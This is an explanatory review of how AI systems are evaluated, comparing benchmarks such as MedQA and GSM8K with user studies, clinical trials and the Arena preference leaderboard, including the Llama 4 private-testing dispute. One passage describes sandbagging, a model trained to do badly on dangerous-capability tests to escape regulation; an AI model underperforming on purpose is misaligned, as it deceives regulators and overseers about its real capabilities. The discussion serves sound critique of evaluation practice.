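# Evaluating AI systems with people and with benchmarks: scale, continuity and context

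## What the two kinds of evaluation measure

Most evidence about the performance of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers run the model on the tasks with no user present. In human-centred evaluation, researchers watch people use the system, measure what they get done with it or ask what they think of it. They sometimes do this in a laboratory and sometimes in a clinic or an office over several months. Benchmarks are the usual method in machine learning, while user studies are more common in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers.

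### One health chatbot, five tests

The cheapest way to test a chatbot that gives health advice is to give it an exam, such as MedQA, a popular benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A program sends each question to the model, checks its answer against the key and reports the percentage correct.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, either by benchmark scores or by people's votes. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting leaderboard for medicine. A clinician enters a question, two randomly chosen models answer side by side, and the clinician picks the better answer, calls a tie or rejects both. A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into a rating for each AI model. By November 2025, the leaderboard had collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians on 12 models.

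In a user study, people work with the system while researchers record their behaviour, results or judgements. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 people in the UK act out written medical scenarios. A situated study takes place where people really use the system, on their own tasks. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) ran one at a primary care clinic in Boston, where 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot, up to five days before an urgent-care visit. Eight weeks after the visit, three physicians read each patient's chart to determine the final diagnosis. AMIE had included that diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 88 of 98 cases and ranked it first in 55.

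Situated studies can also be experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China to one of three groups before a specialist consultation. One group used a chatbot called PreA alone, one used it with staff support, and one did not use it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for those who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it.

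A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly over weeks or months. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to keep a diary for four weeks about the chatbots they used for their own conditions, and collected 587 entries. One woman went to hospital after two chatbots told her that her ear problem needed an examination. Another, recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, consulted a chatbot daily about food, sleep and exercise. A test of a single conversation would have recorded only one moment of either woman's experience. But few researchers follow people for long. In the scoping review *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, only 5 of 33 studies measured effects after the intervention had ended.

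### What people achieve and what they prefer

"Human-centred" is a loose term. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the whole process of building a model. The people it considers include workers who label training data and people who never use the system, such as a patient whose doctor takes notes with it. Within evaluation, the term covers studies of the outcomes people achieve with a system, such as shorter consultations, and studies of their preferences, such as MedArena votes. Tao and colleagues measured both outcomes and opinions, and found that both were better among patients who used PreA, who had shorter consultations and rated their satisfaction higher, at 3.99 out of 5 against 3.41.

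The two kinds of evaluation need not agree. Among the 153 MedArena votes that came with a written reason, about a third cited depth and detail and about a fifth cited accuracy. These figures only hint at motives, because fewer than a tenth of all votes came with a reason and a clinician may have good grounds for wanting detail. The larger difficulty is that a vote records a reaction to an answer, and nobody checks what later happened to the patient.

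In Boston, patients reported high satisfaction with AMIE. But physicians who compared its management plans with the doctors' own, without knowing which were which, rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The patients had never seen AMIE's plans, so they could not object to them. Brodeur and colleagues also cite evidence that patients cannot always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate, and when they can't, a satisfaction survey cannot replace a check of the advice.

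### The ladder of Doshi-Velez and Kim

Tests with real patients are slow and expensive, so researchers look for substitutes. An influential account of what each substitution involves comes from explainable machine learning, which tries to make a model's decisions understandable to people. An explanation is good only if it helps somebody understand, so the field has no set of correct answers to test against. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) arranges the possible tests in three levels.

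Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations by having real people use them on real tasks. For example, if the explanations are meant to help doctors make diagnoses, the researcher might count how many errors doctors catch when using them. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a demanding baseline: how much explanations written by humans help other people with the same task. Evidence from this level relies on the fewest assumptions because people are tested on the task the explanations are meant to support.

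Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict from an explanation what the model will output. Lay people can do this, so the researcher doesn't have to pay trained experts and can recruit from a much larger pool. But the researcher has to assume that the simple task keeps the essence of the real one, and that lay people respond to it much as the intended users would.

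Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. A computer measures a formal property, such as how few factors a model relies on, as a proxy for quality. This avoids the need to recruit and pay participants or get ethics approval, but it assumes that the property tracks what people find understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that experiments with people should normally have shown this first. They allow exceptions for methods that are still immature and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

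Evaluations of the health chatbot fit the same levels. MedQA is functionally grounded because it uses exam accuracy as a proxy for good advice. Acting out a scenario is human-grounded. So is a MedArena vote, although the voters are experts asking their own questions, which that level doesn't require. The studies in Boston and China are application-grounded.

A result from a lower level is useful only if the levels are connected. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose finding the connections with a large matrix. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each cell records how well the method served people on that task. An algorithm could then extract the hidden factors that make tasks alike and use them to predict which methods suit a new task. They expect these factors to include time pressure and the user's expertise. They concede that the matrix would be expensive because every cell needs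 an evaluation in a real application.

### Four kinds of validity

Researchers borrow their terms for flaws in evidence from psychology and the social sciences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts these terms to experiments that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others.

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks this into narrower questions. Content validity is how well a measure covers its subject. Exam questions, for example, resemble only about a third of what clinicians asked on MedArena. Criterion validity is how well a measure agrees with an outside standard, such as whether patients recover. A sound measure should also correlate with related measures and not with unrelated ones.

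A trial of an osteoporosis chatbot shows how the choice of measure can mislead. Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, randomised 100 patients and found that those with the chatbot knew more about the disease when they left hospital, with a median score of 80 against 75. In telephone calls one, three and six months later, they found no significant difference in how well the groups followed the recommended regime overall, although the groups' use of calcium supplements diverged over time. If the researchers had used knowledge as their measure of self-management, they would have reported a clear success. However, the analysis included only 88 patients, so it could have missed a modest effect on behaviour.

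A study has internal validity if its design supports its claim about cause and effect. The Boston study had no control group, and after 50 conversations the researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one to cut delays. Patients viewed AI more favorably after talking to AMIE than before. But between the chat and the survey, a physician spoke to each patient, answered their concerns and corrected any errors. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the physician.

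Dropout is another common problem. In the systematic review *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, 17 studies, more than half of the total, lost over 20% of the chatbot group. If the people who leave are the ones the chatbot did not help, the average for those who remain overstates its benefit.

External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings and times. Cao and colleagues began their diary study with 42 patients. Seven withdrew or fell out of contact, and the researchers excluded ten more whose entries were too brief or off-topic. The remaining 25 patients had a mean age of 25 years, almost all had a university degree, and all had used such chatbots before joining. Their behavior is weak evidence of how an older patient who has never used a chatbot would behave. Excluding patients who wrote little may also have removed those to whom the chatbot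 mattered least.

Ecological validity, a part of external validity, is how closely the test conditions resemble real use. Researchers had earlier tested AMIE on trained actors playing patients from a script. In the Boston clinic, two patients wanted to talk about something other than the complaint on their record, which an actor following a script would not do. Both conversations ended early because the study excluded the new topics, pregnancy and mental health. The clinic study still differed from ordinary use, since a physician watched every conversation live and patients could not take part on a phone.

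### Realism and what it costs

Evaluations differ in both the task and the measure of success. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) treats these as separate dimensions. Context realism is how closely a test resembles the way people will use the technology, and human requirement realism is how closely the measure reflects what those people need from it. An evaluation can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, raters who judge whether a summary is fluent apply a human standard that automatic matching against a reference text lacks, but they do so without knowing who will read the summary or why.

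Liao and Xiao place standard benchmarks low on both dimensions, field studies highest on both, and simulated users somewhere in the middle. They call the map coarse. Their main point is that more realism on either dimension takes more of researchers' time, money and training and places a greater burden on participants. It can also make the measurement harder to control precisely. A less demanding test is therefore a reasonable choice for an early academic prototype, but they consider it irresponsible for an organisation about to release a model widely to rely on such tests alone.

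Requirements also differ between a hospital and its patients, so whether the PreA trial measured the right thing depends on whose requirements one considers. PreA shortened the average consultation by about 1.3 minutes, which helps a crowded hospital. But patients first spent about 3.5 minutes talking to the chatbot, so they spent more time overall, and they waited about as long as patients of comparable doctors. They did report that communication was easier.

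Doshi-Velez has since taken the argument further with Glassman in *Contextual Evaluation of AI*. They maintain that where personal context dominates, the gold standard should be users judging the system's output on their own task when they need it. They rank this above benchmarks and above user studies in which the researcher assigns the task. One clinician may want a summary of a patient's history to look for chronic conditions, while another wants it to check whether a new drug is safe. The same summary could work for one purpose and be dangerous for the other, so it has no single score. On this view, testing in advance can show that a system is bad but cannot certify that it is good. The proposal leaves much of the checking to users, who, as Doshi-Velez and Glassman point out, cannot easily notice what a summary has left out. Judgements tied so closely to one person's purpose are also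 hard to combine into a comparison between models.

### Scale, continuity and contextual nuance

Evaluations this different can be compared on scale, continuity and context. Scale is how many models, tasks and people an evaluation can cover for a given cost. These counts do not rise together. Tao and colleagues enrolled more than 2,000 people to test one chatbot, while MedArena covered 12 models, which appeared about 260 times each on average.

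Continuity is the ability to repeat an evaluation for each new release, so that results stay current and comparable. It depends on how quickly researchers can collect and publish results, and on whether they record exactly which version people used. Huang and colleagues finished collecting data in March 2025 and published in June 2026, 15 months later.

Contextual nuance is how much of the user, the setting and the purpose an evaluation takes into account. A study in a real clinic is realistic, but if it reports one average for everybody, it doesn't show who benefited. Tao and colleagues broke their results down by group and found that high earners and people attending paediatric departments reported no significant difference in how attentive the doctor seemed.

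| Evaluation | Scale | Continuity | Contextual nuance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | High: any number of models, no participants | High: same questions for every release | Low: no user or setting |
| Wu and colleagues | Medium: 12 models, 357 clinicians | Medium: new models can join, but votes build up over months | Medium: clinicians' own questions, no patient outcomes |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Low: one system, 100 patients | Low: seven months of data, model changed midway | High: real visits and charts |
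| Tao and colleagues | Mixed: one chatbot, 2,069 people | Low: a new version needs a new trial | High: real consultations, results by subgroup |
| Huang and colleagues | Low: one chatbot, 100 patients | Low: 15 months from last data to publication | Medium: real patients, mostly fixed questionnaires |
| Cao and colleagues | Low: 25 patients | Low: no fixed model to compare | High: daily accounts of use and motives |

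The continuity rating for the diary study is debatable. Participants used whichever chatbots they liked, often several, so the findings do not depend on one release and may stay relevant longer than an accuracy figure would. For the same reason, repeating the study next year would not show whether a particular model had improved.

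## Benchmarks: what fixed tests show and miss

Once people have written MedQA's questions and answer key, a program can test every new model on them. But people also choose which questions to include, how to present them to the model, which answers count as correct and how to combine the results into one score. Each of these choices can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### From questions to a score

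GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, is a simple example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyzes it step by step. GSM8K's makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. They needed a sample because nobody can test a model on every problem that requires such reasoning. They gave writers varied starting points for new problems and had people check the problems before release.

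A benchmark's choice of questions limits what its scores can show. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score is a poor guide to how accurately it calculates with more awkward numbers.

The tester then adds instructions to each question, such as to answer with a single letter, a number or a structured format that another program can read. A model that knows the answer but breaks the format loses the point. The tester also decides what help to allow. GSM8K's makers gave their model a calculator because they were interested in reasoning rather than arithmetic. Bean and colleagues would rather build such help into the benchmark itself, because otherwise two laboratories with different set-ups can get different scores from the same model.

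GSM8K's scoring rule is an exact match between the model's final answer and the key. This is inexpensive, but it only works for questions with one right answer. For open-ended answers, the tester can pay people to rate them, collect votes as MedArena does, or use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warns that LLM judges are biased in their own favour. Statisticians can correct for this with a small set of answers that people have marked. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

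The last step is to combine the marks. On one test this usually means taking the percentage correct, but comparing models across several tests is harder. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on five tests, and model A beats model B on three of them and loses the other two. A averages 1.4 and B averages 1.6, so A leads. Then a weaker model, C, joins. It comes last on the three tests that A won, and second on the other two, between B and A. A's average becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt compares such leaderboards to voting systems, and reports that adding weak models to popular leaderboards can reorder the top models. Averaging the raw percentages would avoid this reversal, but a test on which scores vary widely would then affect the ranking more than one on which all models score about the same.

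### Sampling error

Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, this score will differ somewhat from the model's score on the whole pool. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference and equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

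Now suppose a second model scores 82% on the same questions. Using the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Say both models got 760 right, the better model alone got another 60 right, and the other model alone got another 40. The models differ on only those 100 questions, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.0 point, so the 2-point gap is just large enough to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the two scores were independent, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

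Few benchmark papers include such calculations. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The formula also assumes a random sample, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random. For the rest, the standard error does not account for any bias in how the questions were chosen.

It also leaves out how the model's answers vary from one run to the next. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an examination of 24 leading language-model benchmarks. At most ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance, and only four came with scripts that let others reproduce the results.

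### A test for release day

A developer can run a benchmark on the day a model comes out, or well before. The questions, answer key and scoring program are files that work with any model that accepts the questions as input. A program can send thousands of questions at once because there are no participants to wait for. The questions stay the same, so developers can compare a new model's score with last year's scores.

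This also makes benchmarks useful during development, when a team may want to know every few days whether a change has helped. But some benchmarks are expensive or slow to run. Eriksson and colleagues mention an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. They also cite researchers who found that some evaluations take weeks or months. Reiter, in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, complains that testers often pick HumanEval, a simple programming benchmark, over the more meaningful SWE-bench because SWE-bench is complex and expensive to run.

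### Stable rankings, unstable levels

The best evidence in favour of benchmarks comes from image recognition. For years, researchers tuned their models against the same public test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Statisticians advise against this, because people who repeatedly see their scores end up fitting their models to the quirks of one test. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for the same task to check how much damage this had done (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models barely changed.

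The leading models stayed at the top of the ranking on the new images, so their lead reflected something more general than familiarity with the old ones. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret because the new images were also more difficult. Either way, a developer could have used the old test to choose a model well, but would have overstated its accuracy by more than ten points by promising customers the old figure.

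Hardt adds evidence from tests that differ much more. Models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in only ten classes. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than accuracy figures, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

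A ranking is enough for many purposes. A team choosing between two designs needs to know which is better and can tolerate some error in the score of each. A shared test can also settle arguments that would otherwise last for years. In 1987, the first speech-recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the most advanced AI systems did no better than supposedly "dumb" statistical methods, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning, the approach behind today's language models.

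Koyejo calls this use of a benchmark a compass and contrasts it with a certificate, which would establish that a system is good enough to release. A team that misreads its compass loses some weeks of training, but when a regulator or a hospital relies on a faulty certificate, patients and other users are harmed. Koyejo cites interviews in which academics considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, while people working on products and policy often found them inadequate for important decisions. On this account both groups are right, because they use the same scores for different purposes.

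The evidence for stable rankings is weaker for language models. The ImageNet-era researchers knew what each model had trained on. Language models train on vast amounts of web text, and one may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. Hardt compares this to ranking students when some have crammed for the exam. The proposed remedy is to give every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. This makes the comparison fairer, but outsiders often can't train the models, and the test then measures a modified model instead of the one people will use. Rankings over many tasks are also unstable in the way the five-test example describes. By October 2026, Quanta Magazine was reporting that Hardt considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

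### What 445 benchmarks measure

A stable ranking may still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues studied how often the makers of language-model benchmarks address construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. The team compared GPT-4o mini's decisions with human ones on 50 papers, then used the model to discard papers that were clearly off-topic, which left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445.

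The reviewers answered a standard set of questions about each benchmark, covering the ability its makers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers. Their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a difference of a few percentage points between two of the review's figures means little.

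| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Its makers define what they want to measure | 78.2% |
| It uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| It relies on exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
| It uses an LLM judge, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Its makers compare models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Its makers offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Even when a benchmark defines the concept it measures, people may disagree with the definition. Of the benchmarks with a definition, 47.8% covered a contested concept, such as harmlessness. Two harmlessness benchmarks can each match its own definition and still rank models differently.

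The low figure for real-world tasks matters most for contextual nuance. Writing a correct database query from a plain-language request, for example, is a complete task that people do at work. Far more benchmarks use tasks invented for the test, such as answering questions about what each speaker in a made-up conversation believes. An artificial task can isolate an ability well, but someone then has to show that the ability carries over to real work. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

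The review covers academic benchmarks but not those that companies release without publishing at a conference. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. However, they think scores have probably risen over time partly because the questions appeared in models' training data, and they note that the benchmark's makers did not analyse the models' errors. They also want more clarity from people who treat GSM8K as a test of general logical reasoning.

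Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the flaws of benchmarks. They started from well-cited critical papers and followed the references backwards and the citations forwards. More than half of the publications dated from 2023 or later. Because they selected for criticism, the review cannot show how common any flaw is, but it does show how a system can get a good score for a bad reason.

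One model that scored highly at identifying collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by over 20%. Doctors want help with patients who have not yet been treated, and the model was much less useful for those patients than one would expect from its score.

Another study in the collection compared existing medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians said they wanted AI to help with. Most benchmarks did not match these needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmark. Reiter describes the same gap from experience with AI for patients. Language models sometimes produce text that patients find upsetting, and Reiter thought GPT-4.5, released in 2025, did this less. But standard benchmarks don't cover emotional tone, so some observers gave the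 improvement little weight. Because few people treat emotional tone as important, researchers have trouble getting support to build a test for it.

Eriksson and colleagues also discuss how a developer can deliberately manipulate results, either by optimising a model for the multiple-choice format or by training it to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities to avoid regulation, which is known as sandbagging. They conclude that benchmarks cannot by themselves provide the safety assurances policymakers are asking for. This matters particularly for European law because the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

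### How benchmarks wear out

A fixed test is easy to repeat, but its results eventually stop being informative. One cause is saturation, when the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems in tiers. When Epoch launched the hardest, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" Other benchmarks have saturated too. Koyejo cites a 2026 study in which close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer distinguished the leading models.

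Errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, nobody would notice when models score around 60%. But a perfect model will score about 98%, and one that scores higher has probably learned the mistakes.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. This can happen by accident, because popular benchmarks and discussions of their answers are all over the web. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of GPT-4 on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy problems added later. The problems had not suddenly become harder, so the model had most likely memorised the old ones. Developers often don't disclose how much their training data overlaps with test data. In October 2024, researchers found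 that only 9 of 30 models came with this information.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, partly because of contamination and a faulty answer key. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that companies choose tools based on leaderboard rankings and that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail. The trail would include checks for leaked questions, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks.

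The third cause is ageing. The correct answers to some questions, such as who holds an office or a record, change over time, but the answer key does not. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular benchmarks of factual accuracy and eight models from different years, using a system that looked up the current facts. It found that a considerable portion of the questions had outdated answers. A newer model loses a point for giving the current answer to such a question, while an older one gains a point for repeating the outdated answer, so an aged test can put models in the wrong order, unlike a test that is merely too easy.

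Benchmark makers can hold some questions back, generate new ones automatically or update the answer key. Each change helps validity but damages continuity. The ImageNet retest showed that scores can fall by more than ten points on new questions of the same kind, so scores on this year's version shouldn't be compared directly with scores on last year's. Testers can repair the series by running old models on the new questions, if those models are still available. This is much cheaper than repeating a clinical trial, but a benchmark keeps its high continuity only with regular maintenance.

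### Humanity's First Exam

Another response to saturation is to change what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. In one, models must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

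The benchmark has 544 prompts, in families of four close variants of the same task. Kelly and colleagues at Google first collected embarrassing failures that people had posted on social media, sorted them into basic skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if it was simple, needed no special knowledge and would make a failure look absurd. At least one of five models also had to have got it wrong at least once in four attempts. To limit contamination, they have published only about a fifth of the prompts.

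The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, so by the usual measure the test was nearly saturated when it appeared on 24 November 2026. When Kelly and colleagues required models to be consistently right across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86% and were spread more widely, from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The lower figure is still fair, because someone who wants to automate a task that runs all day needs to know how often the model will fail, and 97% sounds more reassuring than it should. The stricter score has a larger sampling error, since there are only 136 families. For a model at 86%, the standard error is about 3 points, so models ranked next to each other may not really differ.

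Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that reads text dependably may therefore still be a bad choice for counting items in photographs.

Because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that a model had already answered wrongly, their figures do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Ordinary use would include many requests that no leading model gets wrong. It would also include conversations, in which a user might notice a mistake and ask again, whereas each prompt in the exam is a single question.

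## Human preference ratings at leaderboard scale

Many of the things people ask chatbots for, such as a wedding speech or advice on a quarrel, have no answer key. Preference leaderboards such as MedArena instead rank models by people's votes. Votes are easy enough to collect that these leaderboards can cover hundreds of models, which is rare for an evaluation that involves people.

### From votes to ratings

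Most leaderboards of this kind use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model a single number, its rating, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings. Leaderboards usually print the ratings on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

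and R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of decisive votes, and a lead of 400 points means winning 91%. Only the gaps matter. Adding 100 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,300 by itself is no evidence that a model's answers are any good.

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared even if no one has voted between them, because their results against shared opponents link them. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, since 100 models form 4,950 pairs. But it works only if enough opponents connect the models and voters keep asking for roughly the same kinds of thing. A single rating per model also hides disagreement among voters. If half prefer A 70% of the time and the other half prefer B 70% of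 the time, A and B get the same rating.

Small gaps take many votes to detect. A model that leads by 30 points should win 54.3% of decisive votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting this lead at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.043)² ≈ 1,060 decisive votes between the two models. In this formula, 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single vote, 0.043 is the distance from an even split, and 2.8 is the sum of the z-values for the significance level (1.96) and the chance of detection (0.84). If three votes in ten are ties or rejections of both answers, the total rises to about 1,500. A gap of 15 points would take about four times as many. MedArena's 1,571 votes, spread over 12 models, are too few to separate models this close.

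### Arena

The best-known preference leaderboard began as Chatbot Arena, a UC Berkeley research project, and is now a company called Arena. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported 4,700 valid votes after about a week. Voting works much as it does on MedArena, but anyone can vote and enter any prompt. Visitors can continue the conversation before voting, and can reject both answers by choosing "both are bad". Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot influence it.

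In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), published the same day, gave a much lower count of more than 10 million comparisons. Constantin also reported that Arena's annualized revenue had reached $100 million eight months after it began selling detailed evaluations to businesses, including AI developers whose models it ranks.

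Arena adds new models quickly. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists 13 additions to the main text leaderboard in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to its announcement "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5", and Arena had ranked the model by the next day. Arena can move this fast because it already has a crowd of active voters and can collect votes on a model before release by giving it a false name. It also has a faster substitute called AutoEval, in which an AI model trained to imitate human votes does the voting. Arena can produce an AutoEval ranking in under an hour, labels it as automatic and updates it when enough people have voted.

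Arena has changed how it calculates scores over time. In July 2025 it started giving less weight to models that appear often, and tightened a filter for repeated prompts that removes about a tenth of votes. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using, so Arena added terms to the Bradley-Terry model to correct for both biases. Each change may well improve the ranking, but a difference between a 2024 score and a 2026 score can reflect the change in method as well as differences between the models.

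The voters' standards have changed too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that drew many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language and difficulty, and it also appeared among voters they could follow over time, which is evidence against harder prompts or a new crowd of voters as the explanation. They identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may have been several people.

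The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes came in. People were more often dissatisfied with both answers, but when they chose one, they favored the stronger model about as often as before. This supports using comparisons rather than satisfaction scores to track a model over time. A company that tracked only how many users were satisfied would have concluded that its unchanged model was getting worse. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift by using votes on other unchanged models from the same month as a reference.

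### The dispute over private testing

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena was not the one released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the Arena version was customised to "optimize for human preference".

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the leaderboard covering 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March, while the academic laboratories had tested none. A company could test several variants under false names, see how each scored, and release only the best.

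Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. To measure this effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In a second test, they entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

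The researchers also simulated the advantage, but the paper reports it inconsistently. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, as the company was then called, correctly objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the assumed spread doubles the gain. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped.

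A rough calculation supports LMArena on how much luck can raise a rating. After 3,000 decisive votes against similar opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical entries would be rated about 14 points too high on average. That is far less than 100 points, though it could still change an entry's rank where ratings are close together.

More votes do not remove real differences between variants, so a company that tries 27 versions can find the one whose style voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help developers find their best model. The argument holds if voters' tastes are a good guide to quality and the company releases the version it tested, but Meta released a different one to the public.

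Singh and colleagues also argue that frequent testing gives companies useful data by showing them what people ask. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from Arena, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. To test how much such data helps, they trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of the training material came from Arena. The model's win rate against a rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, did not improve.

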